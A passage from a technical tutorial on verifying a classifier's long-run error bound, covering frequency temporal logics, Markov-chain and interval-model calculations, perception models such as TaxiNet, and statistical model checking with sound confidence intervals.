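Some requirements concern only part of the stream, such as the harmful items. Writing such a requirement as an implication inside G^p counts every step outside that part as a success, because an implication is true whenever its first part is false. Forejt and Krčál use this form for their network service, with the formula G^0.95(q → X r), where q marks a query and r a response. If half the steps contain a query, the service can leave one query in ten unanswered and still satisfy the formula.

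This problem gets worse as the condition gets rarer. If 1% of items are harmful, G^0.99(harmful → ¬fail) holds even for a classifier that misses every harmful item.

PFTL avoids the problem with a conditional frequency. The formula Q≤q⟨ψ₁ ∣ ψ₂⟩ means that ψ₁ holds in at most a fraction q of the positions where ψ₂ holds. The classifier in the class-share drift example, which missed 10% of harmful items, satisfies Q≤0.01 fail but violates both Q≤0.01⟨fail ∣ harmful⟩ and Q≤0.01⟨fail ∣ blocked⟩. Parker's four-state chain likewise satisfies a 1% bound without a condition but violates it under the condition *fail ∨ succeed*.

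The operator also accepts a time interval. For the first 10,000 decisions of a deployment, numbered from 0, the requirement could be

P≥0.95[Q^{0..9999}≤0.01 fail],

meaning that with probability at least 95% they include no more than 100 failures. On a finite interval Q is an ordinary ratio and no limit is involved.

If the condition never holds in the interval, Tomita and colleagues define the formula as true. A short window often contains no harmful items, in which case any bound on misses holds by default. If it contains exactly one, the miss rate is either 0% or 100%. A conditional requirement on a short window therefore needs either a longer window or a second clause that sets a minimum number of relevant items.

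A bound on short windows is hard to meet even without a condition. In 100 items, a 1% bound allows one failure. If failures are independent, the probability that a window contains two or more is 1.7% at the ordinary regime's 0.2% failure rate and 96% at the degraded regime's 5%. In the running example, about 12% of 100-item windows break the bound, although the long-run rate is well within it.

An operator who promises that *every* window will comply, G Q^{0..99}≤0.01 fail, is almost certain to break the promise eventually, because an endless stream has endless opportunities for two failures to fall close together. Since PFTL lets operators nest, a more realistic promise limits the share of bad windows:

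Q≤0.15 ¬(Q^{0..99}≤0.01 fail).

This allows up to 15% of windows to exceed the bound, and the running example satisfies it.

### Whether a target is still attainable

Operators often report on batches of known size, such as a month's decisions. Antonelli and colleagues designed LTLFS, a linear temporal logic of frequencies on finite series, for this situation, with classifier fairness as a leading application. An LTLFS model contains a series of n items, the outcomes observed and a target share for each outcome. The main operators compare the observations with the target in different ways:

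- □_q φ is true if φ has held on at least a share q of the items *so far*.
- ⊙_q φ is true if the occurrences of φ so far already make up a share q of the *whole* series.
- ■_q φ is true if some series that meets the target has φ on at least a share q of the items up to this point.

The difference between □ and ⊙ matters part-way through a batch. Suppose the classifier has failed on 70 of the first 6,000 items in a batch of 10,000. The failure rate so far is 1.17%, so □_0.01 fail is true and the classifier appears to be in breach. But those 70 failures are only 0.7% of the full batch, so ⊙_0.01 fail is false and the classifier may still finish within the bound.

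Antonelli and colleagues prove a test for whether a target remains attainable. Suppose an outcome has occurred l times in the first m items, and the target requires exactly r occurrences in all n. The target is attainable if, for every outcome, l ≤ r and r − l ≤ n − m. The first condition means that the outcome has not already occurred too often, and the second means that enough items remain for the missing occurrences. With r = 100, the batch above passes, since 70 ≤ 100 and 30 ≤ 4,000.

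The target in LTLFS is an exact share, which suits a balance requirement better than an error bound. If the classifier had no failures after 9,950 items, it could no longer reach exactly 100, and the test would report the target as unattainable even though the classifier is doing far better than promised. For an upper bound, only the first condition matters. The promise is broken at the 101st failure, when ⊙_0.0101 fail becomes true. It is certain to be kept once the failures so far plus the remaining items total at most 100, for example after 9,960 items with 60 failures.

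Between these points, an operator may want the probability that the requirement will be met, which LTLFS also addresses. Antonelli and colleagues consider an image generator that should produce three men and three women in six pictures of engineers, but draws a man with probability 75%. If the first three pictures all show men, a balanced set is still possible, but with a probability of only 1 in 64. If the classifier's remaining failures are independent and occur at a rate of 0.64%, its batch finishes with at most 100 failures about 84% of the time. A run of failures that signals a degraded regime would lower that probability.

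### What an algorithm can decide

A formula is of little use for verification if no program can check it. Model checking means determining whether a given model satisfies a formula, or with what probability. Satisfiability is the problem of determining whether any stream satisfies the formula, which can reveal contradictions in a set of requirements. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly for every input.

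Model checking frequency LTL on finite Markov chains is decidable. Forejt and Krčál prove that computing the probability of a formula has the same complexity as for ordinary LTL. Their algorithm replaces each G^p with an ordinary formula about which bottom component the chain enters. Course notes from the University of Padua give the complexity for LTL as doubly exponential in the length of the formula but polynomial in the size of the chain. The doubly exponential growth matters less than it might seem to, because models are usually large and formulas short, as G^0.99 ¬fail is.

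Markov decision processes are harder. Forejt and Krčál's method computes the highest probability that a controller can achieve, but only for formulas in which every frequency bound is 1 and negation applies only to labels, which excludes a 99% requirement in general. A bound on a plain label such as *fail* is still manageable, because it amounts to a bound on a single mean payoff. Chatterjee and colleagues give algorithms that decide, in time polynomial in the size of the process, whether a controller can meet such bounds.

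Tomita and colleagues had no model-checking method for full PFTL. They gave an exact algorithm for finite chains, limited to formulas in which Q applies only to state formulas, and a sampling method for finite windows. A finite window can be expanded into ordinary LTL, but the expansion grows exponentially with the window's length, so it is infeasible for 10,000 items.

Undecidability appears with an operator that looks only slightly more ambitious. In *Erratum to "Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic"* (2020), Bollig, Decker and Leucker define φ U^≥r ψ to mean that ψ holds at some future position and φ holds on at least a share r of the positions before it. An operator might use this to require that at least 99% of decisions be right until the next retraining:

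¬fail U^≥0.99 retrain.

The formula is weaker than it looks because it can be satisfied at any retraining, not just the first. If the error rate is 2% up to the first retraining but the cumulative rate has fallen to 1% by the third, the formula is true.

Bollig and colleagues prove that satisfiability is undecidable for this logic, correcting a flawed proof they published in 2012. The proof uses formulas that force two counts to be equal. If two labels never hold together, and each must hold on at least half the positions in a stretch, then each holds on exactly half. Such formulas can describe the steps of a machine that has two counters and can raise, lower and test each one for zero. No program can decide for every such machine whether it reaches its final step, so no program can decide satisfiability for the logic either. According to Forejt and Krčál, the result extends easily to probabilistic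 systems.

Satisfiability and model checking are undecidable even with much weaker operators, and even on finite traces. *"Most of" leads to undecidability* (Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn, 2020) shows this for a logic whose only temporal operators are "eventually" and one meaning that φ held on at least half of all past positions. If the second operator holds for both φ and ¬φ, then φ held on exactly half of those positions, which again makes it possible to compare counts. Satisfiability is decidable, even with all LTL operators, if the use of negation with the percentage operators is suitably restricted.

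G^p does not allow this construction because finite differences do not affect a limit. G^p cannot distinguish a stream in which two labels have occurred equally often from one in which the first is always a thousand occurrences ahead. This insensitivity makes a long-run guarantee hard to test on a live system, but it also keeps the guarantee checkable on a model.

### Choosing between a limit, a window and a condition

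| What the operator wants to promise | Formula | What a finite record can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The expected long-run error rate is at most 1% | S≤0.01[fail] | Nothing |
| Almost every deployment has a long-run error rate of at most 1% | P≥1[G^0.99 ¬fail] | Nothing |
| The first 10,000 decisions probably include at most 100 failures | P≥0.95[Q^{0..9999}≤0.01 fail] | Whether this deployment complied, but not the probability |
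| In the long run, the classifier misses at most 10% of harmful items | P≥1[Q≤0.1⟨fail ∣ harmful⟩] | Nothing |

A limit formula suits a service with no planned end and no natural reporting period. It gives a model checker a well-defined property to check, but a classifier can satisfy it despite bad stretches of any finite length. If a month at a 5% error rate would do serious harm, a limit formula is the wrong requirement, however small its bound.

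A fixed window suits a contract with reporting dates. The operator must choose its length and accept some probability of a breach, since even a good classifier can exceed the limit in some windows by chance. If every consecutive batch of 10,000 decisions has at most 100 failures, the long-run error rate is at most 1%, because an unfinished batch affects the average less as the stream grows. But the long-run rate can be 0.64% while some batches exceed 1%. For live monitoring, another option is a discounted average, which gives recent items more weight and avoids the window's abrupt cutoff.

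A condition is worth adding when the guarantee is about one class, or when the mix of classes may drift. It works with either a limit or a window, but it reduces the number of items that count. If 1% of items are harmful, a batch of 10,000 contains about 100 of them, and a 1% bound on misses would allow only one miss.

A finite record of decisions cannot establish whether a classifier satisfies a limit formula. For example, a classifier with a 3% error rate over its first million decisions still satisfies G^0.99 ¬fail if it errs on only 0.5% of later decisions.

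## Computing the long-run rate from a model of the classifier and its inputs

A record of past decisions cannot settle a promise about a limit, but a Markov chain with known probabilities can, because those probabilities determine what happens in the long run. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Find the bottom components of the chain.
2. Solve for the stationary distribution within each component.
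3. In each component, multiply every state's share of time by the probability of failure there, and add the results. The sum is the long-run error rate of almost every deployment that ends in that component.
4. Weight each component's rate by the probability of ending there. The result is the expected long-run rate, which the operator S bounds.

The running example has a single bottom component. Let d be the share of items that arrive in the degraded regime. In the long run, the chain enters that regime as often as it leaves it, so

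0.001 × (1 − d) = 0.01 × d,

which gives d = 1/11. The long-run error rate is therefore

10/11 × 0.2% + 1/11 × 5% ≈ 0.636%,

and the classifier meets the 1% bound.

Counting failures over one full cycle gives the same answer. On average, an ordinary spell and the degraded spell after it last 1,100 items and contain 2 + 5 = 7 failures, which gives a rate of 7/1,100, or 0.636%. This calculation depends on the spell lengths only through their averages, so the rate would be the same if every degraded spell lasted exactly 100 items.

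A second component makes the last step matter. Suppose each deployment begins with a trial phase. After each item it moves into the running example with probability 0.009, or into a permanently degraded state with probability 0.001 because of a configuration fault. The trial phase lasts 100 items on average, so 100 × 0.001 = 10% of deployments end in the faulty state. The expected long-run rate is

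0.9 × 0.636% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 1.07%.

S≤0.01[fail] is false, although nine in ten deployments meet the error-rate guarantee. Failures during the trial phase affect neither result, because that phase ends.

The expected visiting time of a temporary state is the average number of visits to it, here 100. Mertens, Katoen and colleagues point out in *Accurately Computing Expected Visiting Times and Stationary Distributions in Markov Chains* (2024) that one system of linear equations gives these times for all temporary states, and that the probability of ending in each final state follows from them. The standard approach instead solves a separate system for each final state.

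### Numerical errors and how to check for them

Models with millions of states are too large for exact algebra, so model checkers improve an approximation step by step. According to Mertens and colleagues, tools such as PRISM and Storm commonly stop when two successive approximations are close together. This does not guarantee that either is close to the true answer.

Stopping an iterative calculation when the change is small can give a very wrong result if the regimes switch rarely. Suppose each regime lasts ten million items on average, so the true long-run error rate is 2.6%. A program starts with a degraded share of zero and repeatedly applies the transition probabilities. After one step the share has risen to 0.0000001. If the program stops once the change is below one in a million, it stops after that step and reports an error rate of 0.2%.

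Mertens and colleagues avoid this by computing a lower and an upper bound and stopping only when the gap between them is small enough. They also compute the stationary distribution from expected visiting times. In their experiments with Storm, this was consistently faster than existing methods, sometimes by several orders of magnitude.

Another safeguard is a certificate, a set of numbers that lets anyone verify the bound without trusting the solver. Give each regime a value h, and check in each regime that the failure probability plus the expected change in h is at most 1%. With h = 0 in the ordinary regime and h = 5 in the degraded one, the two sums are

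- ordinary: 0.002 + 0.001 × 5 = 0.007
- degraded: 0.05 − 0.01 × 5 = 0

Both are below 0.01, which proves the bound. The changes in h along a path sum to between -5 and 5, so their average approaches zero as the path gets longer, leaving only the failure rate.

This argument requires h to be bounded, which is always true when the chain is finite. The argument may fail for a model with infinitely many states, such as one that tracks a backlog of unreviewed items with no maximum size. Earlier rules for such chains added a condition on the chain's behaviour at large times, which state-by-state checks cannot confirm. *Complete Certificates for Long-Run Average Costs* (2026) gives a rule that requires only such checks and is sound for every chain with countably many states. The rule is also complete for irreducible chains that return to each state in finite average time and have a finite expected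 absolute cost in the steady state.

### The algorithm for G^p

The formula G^0.99 ¬fail bounds the rate on each path instead of the expected rate. The algorithm of Forejt and Krčál starts from the stationary share of every state in every bottom component. It then removes the frequency operators one at a time, always choosing a G^p φ in which φ is ordinary LTL:

1. For each state in a bottom component, compute the probability that φ holds on a path starting there.
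2. Average these probabilities over the component, with the stationary shares as weights.
3. If the average is at least p, attach a new label α to every state in the component.
4. Replace G^p φ with F α, meaning "eventually α".

Once no frequency operators remain, any LTL model checker can compute the probability of the resulting formula.

In the deployment with a trial phase, the average for ¬fail is 99.36% in the component that contains the running example and 95% in the faulty component. Only the first component meets the 0.99 threshold and receives the label, so the probability of G^0.99 ¬fail equals the probability of reaching that component, which is 0.9.

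The same steps work when a failure event spans several items. For G^0.999 ¬(fail ∧ X fail), the algorithm uses, for each state, the probability that two failures in a row start there. Failures in the ordinary regime make up 0.182% of items, and another failure follows with probability 0.205%. Failures in the degraded regime make up 0.455%, and another follows with probability 4.95%. Multiplying each share by its follow-on probability and adding the products gives the 0.023% from the earlier discussion of this formula.

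The usual theorems do not justify the averaging step. The ergodic theorem for Markov chains covers *fail*, because whether *fail* holds depends only on the current state. But whether a general φ holds can depend on the entire future of the path. The law of large numbers does not apply either, because the outcomes at different positions are not independent. For example, if φ means "α eventually holds", φ being true at one position makes it true at every earlier position.

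Forejt and Krčál therefore use a law of large numbers for correlated events. Let Y₀, Y₁, … be variables that take only the values 0 and 1 and have the same mean μ. Suppose there are constants r and c between 0 and 1 such that, for all i and j,

E[(Yᵢ − μ)(Yⱼ − μ)] ≤ r^⌊c|i−j|⌋.

Then the average of the Yᵢ converges to μ on almost every path. The condition requires any positive correlation to decay at least exponentially with distance.

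To show that φ meets this condition, they run the chain alongside an automaton that recognises φ. Once the pair has entered a bottom component, φ holds with probability either 1 or 0. The probability that the pair has not entered one after k steps falls exponentially with k. So if two visits to a state are far apart, the outcome for the earlier one is nearly always settled before the later one.

### A formula that can be reused

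Parametric model checking leaves some of the probabilities as symbols and returns a formula. If a is the probability of switching from ordinary to degraded and b is the probability of switching back, the long-run rate is

0.002 + 0.048 · a/(a + b).

The rate depends only on the ratio of a to b. It stays within 1% exactly when b ≥ 5a, that is, when degraded spells average at most a fifth the length of ordinary ones. In the running example they average a tenth, so either a could double or b could halve without the rate exceeding 1%.

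Gerasimou and Zhao (2026) explain in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* that a program does the computationally intensive symbolic work once, and engineers can then insert new estimates without running the model checker again. Gerasimou and Zhao also warn that outdated parameters give misleading results.

The engineer must also decide how quickly the estimates should change. In the Bayesian update that Gerasimou and Zhao describe, the new estimate is an average of the prior estimate and the observed frequency, weighted by the number of observations each represents. Suppose an engineer gives the old value b = 0.01 the weight of 1,000 items, then sees only 4 switches back in 1,000 degraded items. The updated b is 0.007 and the long-run rate is 0.8%. The new data alone would give b = 0.004 and a rate of 1.16%, which is above the bound.

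### How a real classifier enters the model

A neural network has too many parameters to include in a Markov chain. Modelers usually replace the network and its inputs with a confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier assigns each label to items of each true class.

For a screening classifier, this takes little work. The confusion matrix gives the error rates within each class. Combining these with the harmful share of traffic in each regime gives that regime's failure probability, such as the 0.2% before an attack and 5% during it in the earlier example. The matrix does not show how often attacks begin or how long they last, so the switching probabilities have to come from traffic logs.

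Most published work concerns vehicles, where the classifier's output affects what happens next. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) gives an algorithm for building the chain when the true surroundings stay fixed. For each state of the vehicle and each label the classifier might output, the algorithm looks up the controller's next state and adds the matrix entry for that label to the probability of moving to that state.

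In their example, a car has to stop just before a pavement cell if a pedestrian is there. The classifier recognises a pedestrian with probability 10/15, mistakes one for another object with probability 2/15, and sees nothing with probability 3/15. A car that starts at its top speed of 10 must slow down at nine successive steps, which it does if the classifier reports either a pedestrian or an object. It must then correctly see a pedestrian at the last step. The probability of stopping is

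(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089.

Badithela and colleagues print 0.895, apparently a misplaced decimal point.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The researchers divided distance into five ranges and heading into three, and ran the network on 11,108 labelled images. Of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft was heading straight, TaxiNet classified 4,748 as straight, 2,139 as left and 148 as right. The transition probabilities for that heading are therefore 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021.

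The rest of the PRISM model is a simple controller and simple rules for the aircraft's movement. An aircraft that starts on the centre line, heading straight, has a 61% chance of going straight at the first step, a 27% chance of turning right and a 12% chance of turning left. After a right turn, there is a 3.7% chance that the controller orders another, which would take the heading beyond the permitted 35 degrees. The probability of a heading error within two steps is therefore about 1%.

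Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM to compute the probability of exceeding 35 degrees, and of straying more than 8 metres from the centre line, within a chosen number of steps. A calculation over 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second. They also modelled a guard that rejects an image when the network's internal values match patterns associated with large errors, and takes another. About 82% of the images passed, and heading accuracy on those was 76%, compared with 70% on all images. The probability of either error fell with the guard.

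A single matrix can hide large differences between conditions. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the TaxiNet images by lighting and found that heading accuracy was 91% in bright images and 54% in dark ones. They built a separate chain for each condition and joined the chains into sequences of 20-step scenarios. The table gives the worst-case probability of error over two scenarios for an aircraft that has at least a 90% probability of starting centred and straight.

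| Lighting | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled matrix throughout | 30.7% |

The pooled matrix overstates the danger in daylight tenfold and understates it in the dark. Pooling distorts a long-run error rate less, because it is an average. In the running example, a single pooled failure probability would give the correct rate of 0.636% if the test data contained ten ordinary items for every degraded one, but 2.6% if half the items were degraded.

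Watson and colleagues also derive a bound for lighting that changes in an unknown order. If a condition on the starting position ensures that every scenario has an error probability of at most ε, and the position still meets that condition after each scenario, then k scenarios in any order have an error probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For TaxiNet with either kind of lighting, they obtain ε = 0.306, so the bound for ten scenarios is 97%.

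All three vehicle studies check safety over a bounded journey, and none computes a long-run rate. In their models an error ends the journey, so they assess how likely an error is before the journey would otherwise end. The same matrices could give a long-run rate if the vehicle restarted after each error. The stationary probability of the error state would then equal the average number of errors per step.

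### What a confusion matrix leaves out

The vehicle models draw a new label from the matrix at every step, as if errors at successive steps were independent given the true state. But a camera approaching a pedestrian takes a series of similar pictures. If the classifier in the car example always repeated its first answer, the car would stop whenever that answer was "pedestrian", so its probability of stopping would be 67% instead of 9%.

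The independence assumption is pessimistic here, but it can also be far too optimistic. The TaxiNet guard allows ten attempts to get an acceptable image. If each attempt fails independently with probability 0.179, the chance that all ten fail is about 3 in 100 million. But if fog caused the first rejection, it will probably cause the next nine too.

A long-run error rate is less sensitive to this assumption, provided that the classifier's errors do not influence later inputs. In the running example, the rate would still be 0.636% if failures came in clusters within each regime, as long as the failure rates in the two regimes still averaged 0.2% and 5%. This is no longer true if attackers notice which items get through and send more of them, because errors then prolong the degraded regime.

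The matrix also describes only one data set. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the distribution of inputs stays fixed and that the test images are independent samples from it. Even if both assumptions hold, the entries are only estimates. None of the 2,101 images with a true left heading was read as "right", so this error has a probability of zero in the model, but at 95% confidence the data are compatible with a probability of up to 0.14%.

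### Replacing probabilities with ranges

An interval Markov model gives a range for each transition probability. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) defines an interval Markov chain as the set of all ordinary chains whose probabilities lie within these ranges. A model checker then searches the whole set for the lowest and highest results.

The ranges can come from data. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that computes a confidence interval for each unknown probability from the observed transitions, derives the closed formula by parametric model checking, and combines the intervals with the formula to get an interval for the result. The method also covers steady-state rewards, so it can compute an interval for a long-run error rate.

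Suppose the failure probabilities in the running example are known, and a log of 22,000 items contains 20 switches in each direction. Joint 95% confidence intervals for a and b put the long-run rate between about 0.36% and 1.27%, which is too wide a range to settle whether the classifier meets the bound. A log of 110,000 items with 100 switches in each direction narrows the range to between 0.49% and 0.86%, which is enough to settle it. The precision depends on the number of switches, so even a very long log from a single regime would help little. The calculation also assumes that someone can tell which regime each item belongs to.

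When an interval is too wide, Alasmari and colleagues choose which component to test next based on how strongly it affects the result and how much it costs to test. Computing the intervals can also be slow. For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues could not compute confidence intervals beyond a horizon of N = 4 within two hours, even after leaving out all unobserved transitions.

Some interval models let an adversary choose new probabilities within their ranges at every step. The earlier certificate also covers this case. With h = 5 in the degraded regime, both inequalities hold whenever a is at most 0.0016 and b is at least 0.008, so the long-run rate is at most 1% even if a and b vary from item to item within those limits. If both stay at their limits, the rate is exactly 1%. For systems that also have a controller, *Solving Long-run Average Reward Robust MDPs via Stochastic Games* (2023)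 treats the long-run average as a game.

If the range for a transition probability includes zero, that transition may not exist. If a and b could both be zero, the two regimes might be separate bottom components, and the long-run rate could be 0.2% or 5% depending on where the chain starts. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard methods for LTL extend to interval models, but that verification becomes more like solving a game when an interval includes zero and has a positive upper end.

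Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, build an interval model for an automatic braking system. They divide the distance to an obstacle into bins and compute a confidence interval for the detection probability in each. With 20 bins, they would need 99.75% confidence in each interval to be 95% confident in all of them at once. They use a logistic regression to estimate how much the detection probability varies within each bin, and widen the intervals to allow for this variation. The guarantee holds if the widening is at least as large as the true variation.

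They tested the method with an object detector in the driving simulator CARLA. In 500 runs that started 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second, the car crashed 330 times. For every bin width, the range from the full method contained the 95% confidence interval for the true safety probability. Without the widening step, it did so only for small bins. Models that used single estimates did not contain the true probability at any bin width. In a simpler simulation, the full method's ranges were valid but quite wide when the bins were large.

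This is again a bounded-time result, since the car soon either stops or crashes. The confidence intervals also assume independent observations, but the 181,000 data points came from only 500 approaches, or about 360 from each. Neighbouring frames are likely to share errors, so the intervals may be too narrow.

In *Verifying the long-run behavior of probabilistic system models*, Serrano Llerena, Böhme and colleagues (2018) use perturbation analysis to compute upper and lower bounds on a long-run probability when the transition probabilities may be slightly wrong. The analysis doesn't assume how the errors are distributed. In the running example, an error of 0.0001 in *a* changes the long-run rate by about 0.04 percentage points, and the same error in *b* changes it by a tenth of that.

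Such estimates are reliable only for small errors. If a could be wrong by 0.0005 and b by 0.005, extrapolating from these sensitivities would give a worst case of 1.03%, but the exact formula gives 1.31%. The long-run rate is also far more sensitive to errors in a and b when the regimes last longer. If both regimes lasted a hundred times as long, the rate would still be 0.636%, but an error of only 0.00001 in a could raise it to 1%.

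## Checking the bound by simulating runs: how many, how long, and when to stop

Calculating a long-run rate requires a model that is small enough to solve and gives a number for every transition probability. Statistical model checking (SMC) replaces the calculation with simulated runs. For the classifier, the simulator could be a program that feeds synthetic traffic to the real network, or a Markov chain with too many states to solve. The result applies to the simulator, so it does not cover kinds of traffic that the simulator never generates.

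### Independent runs that end in yes or no

In the basic method, the runs are independent, and each continues until it is clear whether the property holds on it. For the requirement P≥0.95[Q^{0..9999}≤0.01 fail], a run is 10,000 decisions and satisfies the bracketed property if at most 100 of them fail. In *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, Daca, Henzinger and colleagues compare estimating the probability that a run satisfies the property to an opinion poll, since the precision depends on the number of runs, not on the size of the state space.

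The number of runs needed depends on how close the true probability of compliance is to the threshold. If the running example starts in the ordinary regime, that probability is close to the 95% threshold. About 1,900 runs, or 19 million decisions, would narrow the estimate to ±1 percentage point, but that probably still wouldn't show whether the system meets the requirement. If the requirement were P≥0.9, about 300 runs would usually be enough to tell.

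The simplest yes-or-no question is whether a single decision fails. Suppose for now that the simulator can draw independent items in their long-run proportions, ten ordinary items for every degraded one. Each draw then fails with probability 0.636%, the long-run error rate, and the task is to estimate this unknown probability.

The Okamoto bound, published in 1959, gives a sufficient number of draws. For an estimate within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, it requires

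k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

An estimate within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence therefore takes about 1.84 million draws. The formula does not depend on the failure rate, so it has to cover the worst case, a rate of 50%, where outcomes vary much more than they do when failures are rare.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses this. At 95% confidence, its upper limit is the failure rate at which there is a 2.5% chance of seeing no more failures than were observed, and its lower limit is the rate at which there is a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many. At a true rate near 0.636%, about 25,000 draws give a precision of ±0.1 percentage points.

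Someone planning the sample doesn't know the failure rate in advance, but can bound it with a pilot sample. If 2,000 draws include 13 failures, a 99% interval puts the rate below about 1.28%. That interval has at most a 1% chance of missing the true rate. If the total allowed chance of error is 5%, that leaves 4% for a second sample. Estimating a rate of 1.28% to within ±0.1 percentage points would then take about 54,000 draws, far fewer than 1.84 million.

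Checking the 1% bound doesn't require a precise estimate of the failure rate. If the rate were 1% or more, the probability of 299 draws in a row without a failure would be below 5%, so a streak that long shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. But a classifier with a rate of 0.636%, which meets the bound, gets through 299 draws without a failure only 15% of the time, so a test this short would usually reject it.

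### The sequential probability ratio test

With Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), the user checks after every draw whether to continue. The user first chooses two failure rates on either side of the bound, such as 0.9% and 1.1%, and a tolerated error probability for each, such as 5%. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the draws' probability at a 1.1% failure rate to their probability at 0.9%. Each failure adds ln(0.011/0.009) ≈ 0.2007 to the score, and each correct decision subtracts about 0.00202. The user stops and concludes that the classifier breaches the bound when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94, or that it complies when the score reaches −2.94.

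With no failures, the test ends after 1,458 draws. Each failure delays a favourable verdict by about 100 draws, because it takes about 99 correct decisions to offset one failure.

| True failure rate | Average number of draws | Usual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,458 | Meets the bound |
| 0.636% | 4,000 | Meets the bound |
| 0.9% | 14,000 | Meets the bound |
| 1% | 22,000 | Either |
| 1.1% | 13,000 | Breaks the bound |
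| 2% | 1,500 | Breaks the bound |

A test with the same error limits and a sample size fixed in advance needs about 26,700 draws whatever the true rate is. The SPRT needs fewer on average, even at the least favorable true rate, but a single test has no maximum length. Its error limits do not apply when the true rate is between 0.9% and 1.1%, the indifference region. Daca and colleagues note that exact stopping limits are hard to find and that practitioners use Wald's simple formulas instead, so the error limits are also slightly approximate.

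### Intervals that miss more often than they should

An interval method is sound if, for every possible true probability, its intervals contain that probability at least as often as the confidence level states. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) checked the default methods of SMC tools against this standard in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*. The textbook normal (Wald) interval is unsound, as are several refinements such as the Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals. Many such methods reach the stated coverage only on average over all probabilities, and their coverage can be poor near 0, where small error rates lie, and near 1.

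For example, suppose 500 draws from the running example contain one failure. The 95% Wald interval ends at 0.59%, below the true rate, while the Clopper–Pearson interval extends to 1.1%. With no failures, the Wald interval shrinks to zero and misses the true rate again. Since 500 draws contain at most one failure 17% of the time, the Wald interval covers the true rate only about 83% of the time.

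The table gives the defaults Budde and colleagues found for estimating probabilities. "Repeated" means the tool recomputes the interval as runs finish and stops once the interval is narrow enough.

| Tool | For a fixed number of runs | For a target precision |
|---|---|---|
| C-SMC | Okamoto (sound) | – |
| COSMOS | Clopper–Pearson (sound) | Repeated Wald |
| FIG | Wilson | Repeated Student's t |
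| HYPEG | – | Repeated Student's t |
| MultiVeSta | – | Repeated Wald |
| Plasma Lab | Okamoto (sound) | Okamoto (sound) |
| PRISM | Student's t | Repeated Student's t |
| SBIP | Normal | Okamoto (sound) |
| SMC Storm | – | Chen (not fully proved) |
| UPPAAL SMC | Clopper–Pearson (sound) | Repeated Clopper–Pearson |
| MODES, before the audit | Okamoto (sound) | Chen (not fully proved) |
| MODES 3.1.281 | Clopper–Pearson (sound) | Clopper–Pearson, size fixed in advance (sound) |

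According to the *Statistical Model Checking* page of PRISM's manual, users can replace the default method with APMC, which applies the Okamoto bound, or with the SPRT if the formula contains a threshold.

Expected rewards, such as a severity-weighted failure count, are harder to estimate soundly. For each of 44 reward problems from a standard benchmark collection, Budde and colleagues computed a 95% confidence interval 5,000 times, each time from 1,000 runs. Coverage of the normal interval was significantly too low on 10 problems and fell to 90.8% on the worst. When they instead recomputed the interval during sampling and stopped once it reached a target width, coverage was significantly too low on 16 problems and fell to 72.3% on the worst.

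Rare but severe failures can cause much larger errors. In one of their examples, one run in 1,000 has a very high reward, which accounts for the whole average. With 500 runs, the normal interval contained the true mean only 39% of the time, because the other 61% of samples included no such run.

A sound method for rewards needs an upper limit on what one run can score. Hoeffding's inequality uses only this limit. Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which bounds the whole distribution of scores and gives an interval up to half as wide. Both can give intervals much wider than necessary. Suppose we simulate 1,000 runs of 10,000 decisions and record the share of failures in each. Both methods have to allow for runs in which every decision fails. The DKW interval for the average share would be about 0.6% to 4.9%, even with ten million simulated decisions.

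### Why stopping at a good moment breaks the guarantee

The Clopper–Pearson interval is sound when the sample size is fixed in advance. UPPAAL SMC instead recomputes the interval as it samples and stops once it is narrow enough, which is not sound because the interval's width depends on the failures seen so far. Suppose the true rate is 1.05% and the tool stops when the interval is at most 1 percentage point wide. It stops after 368 draws with no failures, after 553 with one, and after about 1,350 with ten. Sequences with few early failures therefore end before later failures can correct the estimate. The final interval lies entirely below the true rate about 4.2% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for a Clopper–Pearson interval with a fixed sample size.

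The chance of a wrong conclusion grows with the number of looks. If an analyst computes a 95% interval at ten equally spaced points in a stream of normally distributed data, at least one of the ten will exclude the true value about 19% of the time. An operator who keeps simulating until the upper limit drops below 1% will eventually get a misleading "pass" with probability 1, even if the true rate is exactly 1%. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, by which the running share strays from the true rate infinitely often by more than any margin that shrinks like 1/√t.

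Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found this mistake in the correctness proofs of six earlier works. The methods in those works estimate transition probabilities from simulated steps, compute bounds on the result, and gather more data if the bounds are too far apart. They use the full error allowance on every pass. The researchers found no implementation that reliably fails in practice, because the Hoeffding intervals in these tools are so wide. Replacing those intervals with tighter ones could remove this accidental safety margin.

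### Confidence sequences

A fixed-time interval Iₜ promises that, for each t separately, P(p ∈ Iₜ) ≥ 1 − δ. A confidence sequence Cₜ makes the stronger promise

P(p ∈ Cₜ for every t) ≥ 1 − δ.

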